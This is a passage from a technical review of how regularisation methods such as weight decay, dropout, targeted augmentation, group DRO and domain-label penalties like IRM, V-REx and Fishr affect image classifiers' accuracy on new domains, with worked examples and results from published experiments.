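Here β is the vector of true weights, Σ₀ is the covariance of the features in the target, *v* is their average variance there, and *s*² is the variance of the training noise. The left side is how much the signal varies in the target. The first part of the right side is how much it would vary if all directions varied equally, and the second part accounts for noise. A negative penalty is therefore best when noise is low and the features that matter vary more than average in the target.

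One of their examples has φ = 1.5 and *s*² = 0.01. Half of the signal lies in the target's highest-variance direction (variance about 3) and half in its lowest-variance direction (about ⅓). The left side of the condition is 0.83 and the right side is 0.5 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.77, so the best penalty is negative. Doubling the noise to *s*² = 0.02 would raise the right side to 1.04, and the condition would fail.

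This happens because training shrinks the weights even without a penalty. With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and ridge regression with λ close to 0 picks the smallest. In this example, it recovers only two-thirds of each true weight on average. A negative penalty undoes some of this shrinkage but makes the weights more sensitive to noise.

Patil and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used ridge regression to predict the value of MNIST digits. The best penalty, λ, was 1.03 on an ordinary test set. It fell to 0.48 when they removed the fours from the test set, to 0.00 when they also removed the threes, and to −0.48 when they also removed the twos. According to *A Ridge Too Far* (2025), other recent work has found that the best penalty can be zero or negative even without distribution shift.

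These results don't contradict the experiments of Li and colleagues, in which new domains always needed stronger regularisation. A penalty tuned to one target can be negative if the useful features are stronger in that target. Over many domains, cues may more often weaken or disappear than strengthen. Patil and colleagues also assume that the developer knows the best penalty for the target, and leave open how to find it from data.

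Ridge regression is also an imperfect guide to image classification. Doubling every weight of a linear classifier without a constant term changes its scores but not the class it chooses. The target with doubled weights would therefore cause no loss of accuracy if the task were only to predict the outcome's sign. Weight decay improves a linear classifier's accuracy on a new domain only if it weakens domain-specific cues relative to reliable features. The analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that weight decay could do the opposite when few training images contradict a domain-specific cue.

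## Do weight decay, early stopping, dropout and data augmentation help?

Most image classifiers are already trained with some weight decay, early stopping or data augmentation, and they still lose accuracy on new domains. Stronger regularisation might do better, but the analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues suggests that weight decay and early stopping can also make a classifier rely more on a misleading cue. The results of an earlier experiment with birds on the wrong background are consistent with this.

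### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

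A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land adds just 1.2 points to the training error, so plain training loses little by ignoring them. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the group that currently has the highest:

min over *f* of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

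The sum runs over the *n*_g training images in group *g*, so a developer must know the group of every training image. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises that weight when the group's loss is high, and multiplies each image's effect on the network by its group's weight.

With standard settings, networks trained by either method fitted nearly every training image. A network with zero loss on every image minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried much stronger regularisation, multiplying the usual weight decay by 10,000 for Waterbirds and by 1,000 for CelebA. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Separately, they stopped training after one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for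 CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, plain training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, plain training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Strong weight decay lowered plain training's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. Overfitting doesn't explain the drop, because the network classified only 35.7% of that group's training images correctly. It could no longer fit every image, and errors on a rare group added little to the average loss. With group DRO and strong weight decay, the network still fitted 97.5% of the worst group's training images, and the gap between training and test accuracy in that group shrank from 23 points to 13.

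Early stopping had an even larger effect on plain training. After one pass through the training data, the network correctly classified 7.1% of the worst group's training images, so it had apparently learned the background first. This would be expected from the statistical skew that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

On Waterbirds, group DRO beat plain training by 17 points even with standard regularisation, when both networks had fitted every training image. This result doesn't fit the argument about zero loss, perhaps because the two methods led to different networks on the way there.

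Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of training images in the group. This term has the same form as the complexity terms in learning theory. With *C* = 2, it is 0.27 for the 56 images of waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds under strong weight decay rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

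In these experiments, stronger regularisation helped only when the training objective protected the rare groups.

### Balancing the data instead

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) showed that simpler ways of protecting rare groups work nearly as well. One is to discard images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 training images, less than 5% of the original set. Another is reweighting, which keeps all the images but samples the rare groups more often. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

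| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| Discarding images | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The standard deviations range from 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the differences between the last three methods are mostly within the noise.

Plain training did far better for Youbi Idrissi and colleagues than for Sagawa and colleagues, whose best plain result in a wider search was 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Both teams chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known groups. But Sagawa and colleagues tried only three strengths of weight decay and always used batches of 128 images, while Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' best plain run on Waterbirds used fairly weak weight decay, batches of four images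 and more than 250 passes through the data, so strong regularisation did not cause the improvement on that dataset.

On CelebA, however, the five best settings that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found for plain training all used a weight decay of 0.1, the same strength that had failed to help in the earlier experiment. Across two image datasets and two text datasets, ruling out early stopping and strong weight decay lowered the worst-group accuracy of plain training by an average of 9.4 points. Regularisation can therefore help plain training too, if the developer chooses its strength by accuracy on the rare groups. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead lowered plain training's worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points.

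Without strong regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points, while the method that discards images lost only 1.5. A possible reason comes from linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training images, training without a penalty eventually leads to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the images nearest to this boundary determine where it lies, so counting an image ten times doesn't move it, but deleting images can. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for linear classifiers of this kind that discarding data can lower the worst group's error when features have heavy tails (extreme values are fairly common). Larger groups then contain more extreme examples, and balancing the groups stops one group's extremes from dominating the boundary.

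### From rare groups to new domains

Waterbirds and CelebA don't test a classifier on unseen domains, because every combination of class and cue in the test set also appears in the training set. One combination appears only 56 times, but a developer who can label those 56 images already knows which cue is misleading. Group DRO tolerates some errors in this knowledge. When Sagawa and colleagues defined the CelebA groups using lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups. But reweighting the training images can't protect a group that is absent from them.

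Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz adapted group DRO to unseen domains by treating each source domain as a group, and found it no better than plain training. Used this way, group DRO focuses training on the hardest source domain, which may not resemble the target. It also doesn't discourage the model from relying on a cue that works equally well in every source domain.

The best evidence on weight decay alone in unseen domains still comes from Li and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, where the best penalty was stronger for new domains than for familiar ones. For deep networks, Miller and colleagues found that changing the regularisation mostly moved models along the line that relates source accuracy to target accuracy, so a penalty that doesn't improve source accuracy is unlikely to improve target accuracy. Penalties often don't improve source accuracy. *Regularisation in neural networks*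 (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) tested common techniques on ten datasets without any change of domain. Penalty terms helped only on the numerical datasets, not on the images, and in many cases regularisation made performance worse.

Early stopping can help or hurt. It lowered accuracy on the rare groups in Waterbirds because the network learned the background first. On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found that training the last layer for longer usually lowered accuracy at the new hospital, so stopping sooner would have helped.

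Stopping fine-tuning early can also preserve effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the level predicted from its source accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports that models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the end. The finished model can still be more accurate on the target. Suppose a partly fine-tuned model scores 80% on the source and 65% on the target, where the usual trend predicts 60%. If the finished model scores 90% and 70%, exactly on the trend, it has no effective robustness but is more accurate on both.

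### Dropout

A conventional dropout rate is about 50%. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) raised it to 90%, but only for the features that feed the last layer and only during fine-tuning. It multiplied the remaining features by 10 to keep the average input to that layer the same.

One argument for very high dropout rates is based on gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned one sufficient feature gets little signal to learn others. If, for example, a bobcat's ears, its short tail and the log behind it each identify the animal perfectly in the source images, a network may learn to use only the log and fail at a camera where there is no log. If dropout removes each feature from 90% of training steps, a network that depends on any one of them will have a high loss, so it has to use as many features as it can. Features that were redundant in the source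 domains may be the only ones available in the target domain.

Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on three domains of each dataset and tested it on the fourth. They chose the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time by accuracy on held-out images from the three source domains, as a developer could in practice. The table gives accuracy on the fourth domain.

| Dropout rate | VLCS | Office-Home | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
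|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3% | 71.4% | 87.3% | 51.0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 80.1% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| 95% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% |

The gain is modest but consistent. Zhang and Bottou compared dropout rates by accuracy on the target domain, so their choice of 90% may have benefited from information that a developer wouldn't have. The exact rate matters little, though, since a 50% rate gave about two-thirds of the improvement. With ViT-L-16, a much larger vision transformer, average accuracy rose only from 70.5% to 71.4%, with no change on Office-Home.

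The benefit also depends on pretraining. When Zhang and Bottou trained a network on VLCS from random initialisation, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both source and target. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet using an older recipe with simpler augmentation, 90% dropout raised average accuracy only from 70.0% to 70.6%. Plain fine-tuning of the network with richer pretraining reached 72.0%. Zhang and Bottou conclude that heavy dropout makes a network use the features it already has but makes it harder to learn new ones.

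Redundant features are most useful when a cue disappears in the target domain, and the four datasets mainly contain shifts of this kind. A cue that reverses is harder to deal with. In Colored MNIST, dropout might lead a network to use shape as well as colour, but it would not train the network to ignore colour.

### Hiding the strongest features

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, proposed switching off the most predictive features instead of random ones. Each step of their method, representation self-challenging, has three parts:

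1. *Locate.* Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each feature, which measures how much a small increase in the feature would raise the score.
2. *Mute.* Set the features with the largest gradients, the top *p*%, to zero.
3. *Update.* Compute the loss from the remaining features and adjust the whole network to reduce it.

In the default version for a ResNet, the features form a 7 × 7 grid over the image, and the method mutes whole cells. If the cells around the log contribute most to the score for "bobcat", the network has to classify the image without them. A larger *p* forces the network to use more of the image, but too large a *p* may leave no predictive features.

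The method cannot distinguish a domain-specific cue from a reliable feature. If the bobcat's ears are the strongest evidence, the method hides them, and the network may learn to use the log instead. Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on its error, but the proof treats the features as fixed and assumes that the loss changes little when the strongest ones are missing.

A later comparison, *CNN Feature Map Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2023), found no clear benefit. Ballas and Diou retrained several methods on the same ResNet-50 and averaged three runs of each. Their printed Office-Home score for plain training is inconsistent with its printed average, so the table omits that dataset.

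| Method | PACS | VLCS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83.3% | 76.8% | 46.3% |
| Self-challenging | 83.6% | 76.0% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 83.7% | 78.6% | 46.1% |
| Ballas and Diou's method | 85.1% | 77.5% | 50.3% |

Ballas and Diou's method crops, flips, rotates, blurs and adds noise to some of the feature maps inside the network. It did better than plain training on all three datasets, but they tried several versions of it while running the other methods with the settings from the original papers. On Office-Home, different combinations of the five alterations scored from 66.0% to 69.7%, so a developer without access to the target domain might have picked a much weaker version.

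In the more recent *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to learn which feature channels to turn down, rather than choosing them at random, and then apply ordinary dropout at a rate of 20%. They report better results than leading methods on new hospitals in Camelyon17 and new cameras in iWildCam. Training also includes a penalty based on domain labels and several other loss terms, so these results don't show that the learned masks or the dropout caused the improvement.

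### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It draws a number *a* between 0 and 1, forms the image *a x*₁ + (1 − *a*) *x*₂, and blends the labels in the same proportions. With *a* = 0.7, a photograph of a dog and a sketch of a horse become a double exposure with the label "70% dog, 30% horse". Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a version that takes the two images from randomly paired domains, so the network trains on styles between those of the source domains.

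In the comparison by Ballas and Diou, mixup improved on plain training by 1.8 points on VLCS but made little difference on PACS or TerraIncognita. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, found that mixup and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, sometimes lowered accuracy on new domains. They suggest that mixing images can destroy useful information, for example by distorting the shapes of cells on tissue slides.

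### Choosing which features to remove

In the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, even plain training includes augmentation on the photographic and drawn datasets. The benchmark randomly crops, mirrors and changes the colours of images, and turns a tenth of them grey. They used no augmentation on Colored MNIST, where colour is known to be the misleading feature, because turning every digit grey would remove the problem instead of testing whether a method can solve it.

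Outside such benchmarks, developers can use what they know. Gao and colleagues worked out which features an augmentation should remove. Some features that vary between cameras are misleading, such as the number of trees in view, while others are useful everywhere, such as signs of savanna or forest, because elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. A *generic* augmentation, such as a mirror image, changes neither kind of feature. A *domain-invariant* augmentation randomises both kinds, and a *targeted* augmentation randomises only the misleading ones.

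They analysed these options in a linear model that predicts a number, with *D* source domains and unlimited images from each. When there are few domains, the misleading features can identify the domain and therefore its habitat. A model could learn that two trees and a rock mean savanna. Let *K* be the extra error on new domains from ignoring habitat altogether, compared with the best possible model, and let *p* be the number of features that vary between domains. Gao and colleagues proved the following about the average extra error:

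- With no augmentation or a generic one, it is at least *K*(1 − *D*/*p*) when *D* is smaller than *p*.
- With a domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly *K*, however many domains there are.
- With a targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D* once there are enough domains.

In an example with 250 domains, 5 useful habitat features and 500 misleading ones, each feature's variance is ten times as large between domains as within them. The extra error is then at least 50% of *K* without targeted augmentation, but at most about 3% of *K* with it. In simulations with few images, generic augmentation reduced the error on new domains because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples, but it was much less effective than targeted augmentation.

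For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut animals out of their pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. This changes the trees and rocks while roughly preserving the habitat. The table gives macro F1.

| Training on iWildCam | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Animals pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
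| Animals pasted onto backgrounds where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Among generic augmentations and domain-invariance methods, the best score on new cameras was 33.3. Pasting animals onto any background beat this, so most of the benefit came from breaking the link between an animal and its camera. Using only backgrounds from the animal's habitat added another 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues found a larger difference, 4.1 points, in a similar experiment with birdsong recordings.

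Generic augmentations moved models along the line that Miller and colleagues had found relating scores on familiar cameras to scores on new ones. The model trained with the targeted augmentation was above that line, so its score on new cameras improved more than its improvement on familiar ones would predict.

For Camelyon17, the targeted augmentation randomly varied the colours of the two stains that laboratories use on tissue. Accuracy at the new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best other method. This 15-point gain is more than twice the standard deviation that Koh and colleagues measured between training runs.

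To use targeted augmentation, a developer must know which feature differs between domains and be able to change it without damaging the rest of the image. Stain colour is easy to augment because pathologists know it varies and software can alter it. Moving animals between backgrounds requires an outline of each animal. It is much less clear what a developer should randomise when the change is from photographs to sketches.

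Targeted augmentation helped less when training started from a stronger model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, targeted augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP did better on both datasets than the smaller networks did with it.

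## Do penalties that use domain labels remove domain-specific cues?

Penalties based on domain labels require less knowledge than targeted augmentation, since the developer only has to know which domain each source image came from. Most of them minimise

average source loss + λ × (a measure of how much the source domains differ)

Depending on the method, these penalties compare the network's features, losses or gradients across source domains. They all rely on the source domains differing from one another in the same ways that the target will differ from them, so none of them penalises a cue that works equally well in every source domain.

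### Making the features look alike

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, proposed a penalty on differences between the features' covariance matrices. A covariance matrix *C* records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For two domains A and B and *d* features, the penalty is

(1/4*d*²) ‖*C*_A − *C*_B‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If a feature that responds to bright colours varies a lot among cartoons but little among photographs, the network can lower the penalty by weakening that feature. It could also map every image to the same point, which makes the penalty zero but the features useless, so the ordinary loss has to stay in the objective. Sun and Saenko designed the method for domain adaptation, with unlabelled target images as one of the two domains. In domain generalization, both domains are sources.

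Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), described in Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues' *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), add a second classifier that learns to identify an image's domain from its features. The feature extractor minimises the label loss minus λ times the domain loss, so its features become less useful for identifying the domain. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) showed how to do this with ordinary backpropagation, using a "gradient reversal layer" that passes the features to the domain classifier unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ.

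CORAL and DANN help when useful features have the same distribution in every domain and misleading ones don't. In Colored MNIST, the misleading feature is colour, and about half of the digits are red in every domain, so neither method penalises a network that uses only colour. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021) report in *Fishr* that CORAL averaged 58.6% on Colored MNIST, compared with 57.8% for plain training, even when they chose the settings by accuracy on the target domain. Matching the features within each class could work here, according to Arjovsky and colleagues, but would fail if the mix of digits also changed between domains.

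Matching can also remove useful information when class proportions differ between domains, as Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. If DANN made the features identically distributed at both hospitals, the classifier would have to diagnose pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals would then average at least 16.5%, half the 33-point difference in pneumonia rates. Labelling every image pneumonia-free gives an average error of 17.7%, so a classifier using completely matched features could improve on that by at most 1.2 points.

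### Why invariant risk minimization penalises colour

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares how features relate to labels, rather than how the features are distributed. It looks for features Φ on which one last layer *w* is the best possible in every source domain:

minimise Σ *R*_e(*w*∘Φ) over Φ and *w*, where *w* must minimise *R*_e(*w*∘Φ) in every domain *e*

Here *R*_e is the average loss in domain *e*. Checking the condition exactly would mean training a separate last layer for each domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore treat the network's output Φ as a finished score, multiply it by a number *w* fixed at 1, and penalise the slope of each domain's loss with respect to *w*:

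Σ [ *R*_e(Φ) + λ (d*R*_e(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

A slope other than zero means that scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that domain.

In Colored MNIST, suppose a rule gives a score of *s* to the label its cue points to. The rule's confidence in that label is σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If the cue is right with probability *p*, the best score is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the slope is *s*(σ(*s*) − *p*). The table compares a rule based on colour with one based on shape. Cells with two values give one for each source domain.

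| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| How often the cue is right | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% |
| Best score in each domain | 2.20, 1.39 | 1.10, 1.10 |
| Best score for the pooled images | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Slope at the pooled score | −0.087, +0.087 | 0, 0 |
| Loss at the pooled score | 0.34, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.56 |

The colour rule is 85% confident everywhere, which is too low for the first domain and too high for the second. No single confidence level is right for both, so IRM penalises the rule. The shape rule has the right confidence in both domains, so it gets no penalty. But its losses across the two domains add up to 0.28 more than the colour rule's, and the colour rule's penalty, the sum of its squared slopes, is only 0.015 before weighting. The shape rule therefore has the lower total only when the penalty's weight, λ, is about 20 or more.

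With a strong IRM penalty, a small network scored 70.8% on the source domains and 66.9% on the target, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% under plain training. The penalty removed most of the network's reliance on colour.

However, as with the output penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues, a developer with only source images would probably not have chosen this setting. IRM averaged 67.7% over the domains of Colored MNIST, about ten points more than plain training, when Ramé and colleagues chose settings by target accuracy. In a comparison by Krueger and colleagues, with settings chosen on source images, IRM averaged 51.8% and plain training 52.0%.

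IRM also helps little under covariate shift, where an image's correct label never depends on its domain, because a network that uses everything in the image can already satisfy IRM's condition. In most standard benchmarks, the domains differ in style or scenery rather than in what a cue means, so IRM has little to correct.

### Equal losses in every domain

The last row of the table suggests a simpler test, which is whether the loss differs between domains. The method that Krueger and colleagues call V-REx minimises

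Σ *R*_e + β Var(*R*₁, …, *R*_m)

where *m* is the number of source domains and β is the strength of the penalty. The colour rule's loss rises by 0.17 when colour's reliability falls from 90% to 80%. It keeps rising at the same rate as reliability falls further, and reaches 1.72 in the target, where colour is right 10% of the time. A small difference between the source domains can therefore warn of a large loss in a more extreme domain. With the settings tuned for IRM, V-REx scored 68.7% on the target.

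Equal losses are the wrong goal when one domain is harder than another. If one camera takes blurred pictures, even the best classifier has a higher loss there, and V-REx can only equalise the losses by making worse predictions on the sharp pictures. IRM allows this higher loss as long as a given score means the same probability for both cameras. In simulations where the noise varied between domains, V-REx did poorly and IRM did well.

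V-REx did better than IRM, reversing the earlier order, when Krueger and colleagues made the proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour differ between the source domains of Colored MNIST. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades of colour.

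### Agreement between gradients

Other methods check whether the source domains pull the network's weights in similar directions during training, as in the toy example of *Gradient-Guided Annealing*. This check is not enough to exclude colour, because both domains pull towards colour, and more strongly than towards shape. Relative to a perfectly reliable feature, the early pull towards colour is 0.8 in one source domain and 0.6 in the other, while the pull towards shape is 0.5 in both. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) object more generally that the dominant direction may itself come from misleading features.

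Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares how much the gradients vary from image to image. For each weight, it computes the variance *v*_e of the loss gradient over the images in domain *e*. With *E* source domains and an average variance *v*, the penalty is

(1/*E*) Σ ‖*v*_e − *v*‖²

If a network's only feature is a cue that is right with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). For colour, this is 0.09 in one source domain and 0.16 in the other, while for shape it is 0.1875 in both, so Fishr penalises only colour.

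The variance matters because, near the end of training, it approximates the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. If the curvature for a weight is 0.1 in one domain and 10 in another, a change in that weight that raises the loss by 0.01 in the first domain raises it by 1 in the second. Ramé and colleagues regard such a mismatch as a sign that the network's solution suits one domain by accident.

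With IRM's settings, Fishr scored 69.6% on Colored MNIST's source domains and 71.2% on the target. It also brought the losses in the two source domains close together, much as V-REx does. For larger networks, Ramé and colleagues apply the penalty only to the last layer, where it added 2.7% to the training time on PACS.

*DSP-Reg* (Han, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) weights its penalty separately for each parameter. It measures a parameter's sensitivity in each domain by its average squared gradient, then divides the standard deviation of these sensitivities across domains by their mean to get a coefficient *c*_k for parameter *k*. Sensitivities of 2, 2 and 2 give a coefficient of 0, while 1, 1 and 4 give 0.71. The penalty is λ Σ *c*_k *g*_k², where *g*_k is the gradient of the pooled loss, and training updates the coefficients every two passes through the data.

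DSP-Reg averaged 66.7% on the five standard benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for plain training and 66.3% for the two best earlier methods in the comparison. On PACS, it scored 87.5%, which fell to 85.5% with λ set to zero and to 85.8% with every coefficient set to 1. Most of the gain on PACS therefore came from comparing domains rather than from penalising gradients in general.

The baseline is not strong. Its scores on all five datasets match those listed in Sener and Koltun's *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, so they probably come from an earlier benchmark run. DSP-Reg averaged 71.9% on the four datasets other than DomainNet. Zhang and Bottou reached 72.0% on the same four with plain fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 with richer pretraining.

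It is also unclear whether DSP-Reg works by removing domain-specific cues. The penalty applies to gradients, which are zero on average wherever the pooled source loss is at a minimum. The best colour rule for Colored MNIST is such a minimum, so its penalty on the full training set would be zero. But training uses small batches, whose gradients aren't zero. The penalty may therefore favour solutions where the loss is similar from batch to batch, which is different from ignoring a cue.

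### Learning the penalty from simulated shifts

Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, learn the penalty itself. It has the form Σ φ_k |θ_k|, where θ_k is a weight in the last layer and φ_k is how strongly to penalise it. Training repeats three steps with randomly chosen pairs of source domains:

1. Train a last layer on one domain for a few steps, using the current penalty.
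2. Measure its loss on the other domain.
3. Adjust the φ_k to lower that loss.

If a weight makes the classifier rely on a log that appears in only one camera's images, penalising that weight lowers the loss on the other camera's images, so the weight's φ_k should rise. The final network then trains on all the source domains with the learned penalty.

Simulating shifts between source domains works if they resemble the shift to the target domain. They don't in Colored MNIST. Colour is less reliable in one source domain than in the other, but it still helps predict the label in both, so training on the simulated shifts does little to stop the classifier from using it.

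### Too few domains

Colored MNIST is an easy case for IRM because it has only one misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data with several such features. Each image in their model has reliable features, which relate to the label in the same way in every domain, and *d* misleading features, whose average values for each label depend on the domain. They assume unlimited images from each of *E* source domains.

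For linear models, if *E* is greater than *d*, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only reliable features, except in unusual coincidences. If *E* is *d* or less and the domains' averages are linearly independent, some classifier that uses misleading features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower source loss than the reliable one. IRM therefore ranks that classifier above the reliable one, however strong the penalty.

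For example, suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and two background features average 2*y* and *y* at one camera and *y* and 2*y* at another, with the same noise throughout. Each feature alone would need a different weight at each camera. Their sum averages 3*y* at both cameras, so the same weight is best for it at both, and IRM does not penalise it. At a third camera, where both features average −*y*, the sum points to the wrong label. A third source camera could have exposed the problem, but more background features would require more cameras. PACS has three source domains, and drawing styles surely differ in more than two ways.

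Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved that linear IRM works with enough sufficiently different domains. They hoped that a few would be enough in practice, since two often were in their experiments.

For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only reliable features on images resembling one of the source domains and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on all others. When there are many misleading features, it uses only reliable ones on almost every source image, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a new domain far enough from the sources, it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier on almost every image, and it is wrong on nearly all of them if the misleading features have reversed strongly enough. The result proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Similar results hold for V-REx and other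 alternatives to IRM.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical penalty can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems with unlimited data, and can do worse than plain training. With limited data, it was also very sensitive to which examples were in the sample.

### When the network fits every training image

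A large network can bring these penalties close to zero by fitting all of its training images. If an image's score in favour of its correct label is *m*, the image contributes −*m*/(1 + e^*m*) to the slope that IRM penalises, which is −0.0005 when *m* is 10. A network that is this confident and correct on every source image has almost no IRM penalty in any domain. Its losses are all close to zero, so they barely differ between domains and the V-REx penalty is also small. Its gradients are too small for Fishr to have much effect.

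On Colored MNIST, the network could fit every training example by using colour for most digits and memorising the rest. Group DRO had the same problem on Waterbirds, where it needed strong weight decay or early stopping to reach its best results. Penalties based on domain labels may also need other regularisation to keep the network from doing this.

Arjovsky and colleagues are more hopeful about cases where some model makes no errors in any domain. Looking for zero training error is then a sensible way to find that model, although this would take data from many domains. Photographs of animals may be such a case, but Colored MNIST is not.

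### Smaller gaps but higher source error

A penalty can also do harm by raising the source error. Sener and Koltun use this to explain why such methods often narrow the gap between source and target but lower target accuracy. Compared with plain training, CORAL narrowed the gap on seven of nine WILDS problems but also lowered target performance on seven.

Their alternative puts the source loss first:

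minimise Penalty(θ) over θ, where θ must minimise the source loss

Sener and Koltun call their method satisficing domain generalization (SDG). At training step *t*, the update may differ from the ordinary gradient of the source loss by at most *D*/√*t*, where *D* is a constant. Within this limit, the algorithm looks for an update that lowers the penalty. To simplify the search, it takes the size of each parameter's update from plain training and chooses only the sign. The limit shrinks over time, and Sener and Koltun prove that, under standard assumptions, updates within it bring the network to a point where the slope of the source loss is zero. An ordinary penalty has a fixed weight λ, which can keep the network from reaching such a point.

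The table gives their results for three image datasets, with the source score before the target score. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam, accuracy for Camelyon17 and worst-region accuracy for FMoW.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.0, 31.0 | 93.2, 70.3 | 58.3, 32.8 |
| CORAL | 43.5, 32.8 | 95.4, 59.5 | 55.0, 31.0 |
| CORAL with SDG | 48.1, 34.6 | 95.5, 75.2 | 56.0, 33.9 |

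SDG improved CORAL's target score on all three datasets and on the other four WILDS datasets in the experiment, which involve other kinds of data or tasks. With SDG, CORAL beat plain training on five of the seven. SDG computes a separate gradient for each domain, which raised the time for one pass through Camelyon17 from 19 minutes to 72.

These results support the method more than the explanation for it. On iWildCam, SDG raised both scores, as expected if CORAL had been fitting the sources poorly. But on Camelyon17, CORAL was already more accurate on the sources than plain training, and SDG raised target accuracy by nearly 16 points while leaving source accuracy almost unchanged. Excess source error therefore can't explain CORAL's low target accuracy there, and neither can class proportions, since half of the patches contain tumour. Part of the gain may be noise, because the standard deviation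 of target accuracy across training runs was 7.7 points for CORAL and 4.4 with SDG.

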